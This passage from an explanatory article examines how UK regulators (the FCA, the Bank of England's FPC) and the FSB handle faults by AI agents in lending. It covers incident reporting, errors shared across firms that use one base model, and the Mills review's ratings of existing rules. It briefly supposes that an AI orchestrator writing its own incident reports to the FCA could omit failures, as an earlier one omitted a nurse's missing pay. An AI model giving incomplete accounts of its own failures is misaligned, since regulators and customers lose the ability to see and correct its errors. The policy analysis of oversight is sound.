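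A customer's own AI agent could also be involved in a failure, for example by entering the wrong income when it applies for a loan on her behalf. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise such agents, what customers have authorised them to do and how customers can get help when something goes wrong, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, considers liability and compensation for automated transactions unresolved, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

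### Incident reports and faults across firms

According to Legal 500, the FCA said in October 2026 that firms will have to report near-misses as well as serious AI failures under its current rules for major incidents. Suppose the bank's circuit breaker trips and staff correct 50 wrong refusals before the letters go out. Reporting this near-miss could still help another lender that has no circuit breaker and whose agents misread the same payslips.

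Firms can report only the faults they notice, so reporting is much better suited to outages than to silent errors. A fault spread across many firms can also go unreported because its effect at each firm falls below the reporting threshold. Suppose 20 lenders use the same base model and each wrongly refuses 30 customers a month because of one payslip format. If each lender reports only faults that affect at least 100 customers, regulators receive no reports of the 600 wrongful refusals each month.

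If brief reports of smaller faults recorded the model version and the type of document, a regulator could see that 20 minor problems had one cause. The model provider might see the pattern sooner, but the critical third parties regime doesn't require providers outside it to report to the UK's financial regulators.

The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), says firms are starting to use AI to investigate cyber incidents, and warns that errors in the output can enter regulatory reports and affect what a firm says long afterwards. An orchestrator that summarises its own failures for the FCA could leave some out, as the earlier one left out the nurse's missing pay.

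Mills argues that checking one firm at a time cannot reveal these shared risks. The review recommends a coordinated response to system-wide AI incidents, and recommends that the FCA use its own AI tools to look for patterns across firms. Human supervisors would still decide when to intervene. But if the FCA's tools used the same base models as the lenders' tools, they might misread the same payslips, so their findings would also need to be checked against other evidence.

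The FCA is putting six of Mills's seven recommendations into practice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Handling faults that cross borders will take more than this, because a model provider may serve banks in dozens of countries while each regulator receives reports only from its own firms.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Mills concludes that the UK framework is sound but under growing strain. The review rates how well each set of rules works as people hand more of the process to AI. The first two columns below correspond to the 100 cases a day that reviewers see at the invented bank, and the third to the 900 they don't see.

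| Rules | Person decides on AI's recommendation | Person authorises a prepared action | Person only monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works well | More complex | Under pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Works well | More complex | Under pressure |
| Operational resilience | More complex | Under pressure | Possible failure across the system |

Operational resilience comes under pressure first because many firms may rely on the same suppliers, even when people make every decision. These ratings are judgements based partly on 140 written submissions. Regulated firms have an interest in keeping flexible rules they already know, so their support is better evidence that the rules are workable for firms than that they protect customers.

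Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, was more critical in June 2026, saying that the framework was not built for autonomous agents. Her position still overlaps with Mills's, since the review also finds the greatest strain where AI acts and people only monitor it. In practice, they disagree about how much of the framework has to change, and how soon.

Others prefer to use the existing rules more fully. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not seeking new powers over AI for now. In November, Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the FPC, compared AI agents with human agents who may not act in the interests of the people they work for. He called for good governance, transparency and accountability, but not new regulations.

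Comparing AI agents with human agents supports rules about responsibility, because banks have long had to answer for their staff and contractors. The comparison is less helpful for failures that share a common cause. Twenty lenders using the same base model might all start misreading the same kind of payslip on the same morning, which is unlikely if they rely on 200 human underwriters.

The AI stress tests that the Treasury Committee called for in January 2026 would add most by looking for unnoticed errors in lending. UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, with an emphasis on disruption at many firms at once. Business Quarter describes another project, Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements study AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. Neither would necessarily reveal these lending errors.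 Regulators could look for them by giving the same 200 invented loan applications to many lenders and checking whether they wrongly refuse the same applicants.

International standards remain voluntary. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, consulted on sound practices for AI. The proposed practices include clear limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). A limit based on payment size would send some large loans to a reviewer, but it would not catch the refusal of the nurse's loan, which moves no money. To catch it, the bank would have to count refusals as high-risk actions too.

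The FPC's concern has broadened over the year. Its July assessment concentrated on AI's role in cyber-attacks and on firms' ability to keep operating, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). By 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was also warning that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions between them. It added that common technologies and providers were connecting the financial system more deeply.

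The committee thinks firms still make limited use of agents in systemically important functions, and it wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. For the invented bank, this would mean showing that its controls work for 20 automatic decisions a day before it allows 900.
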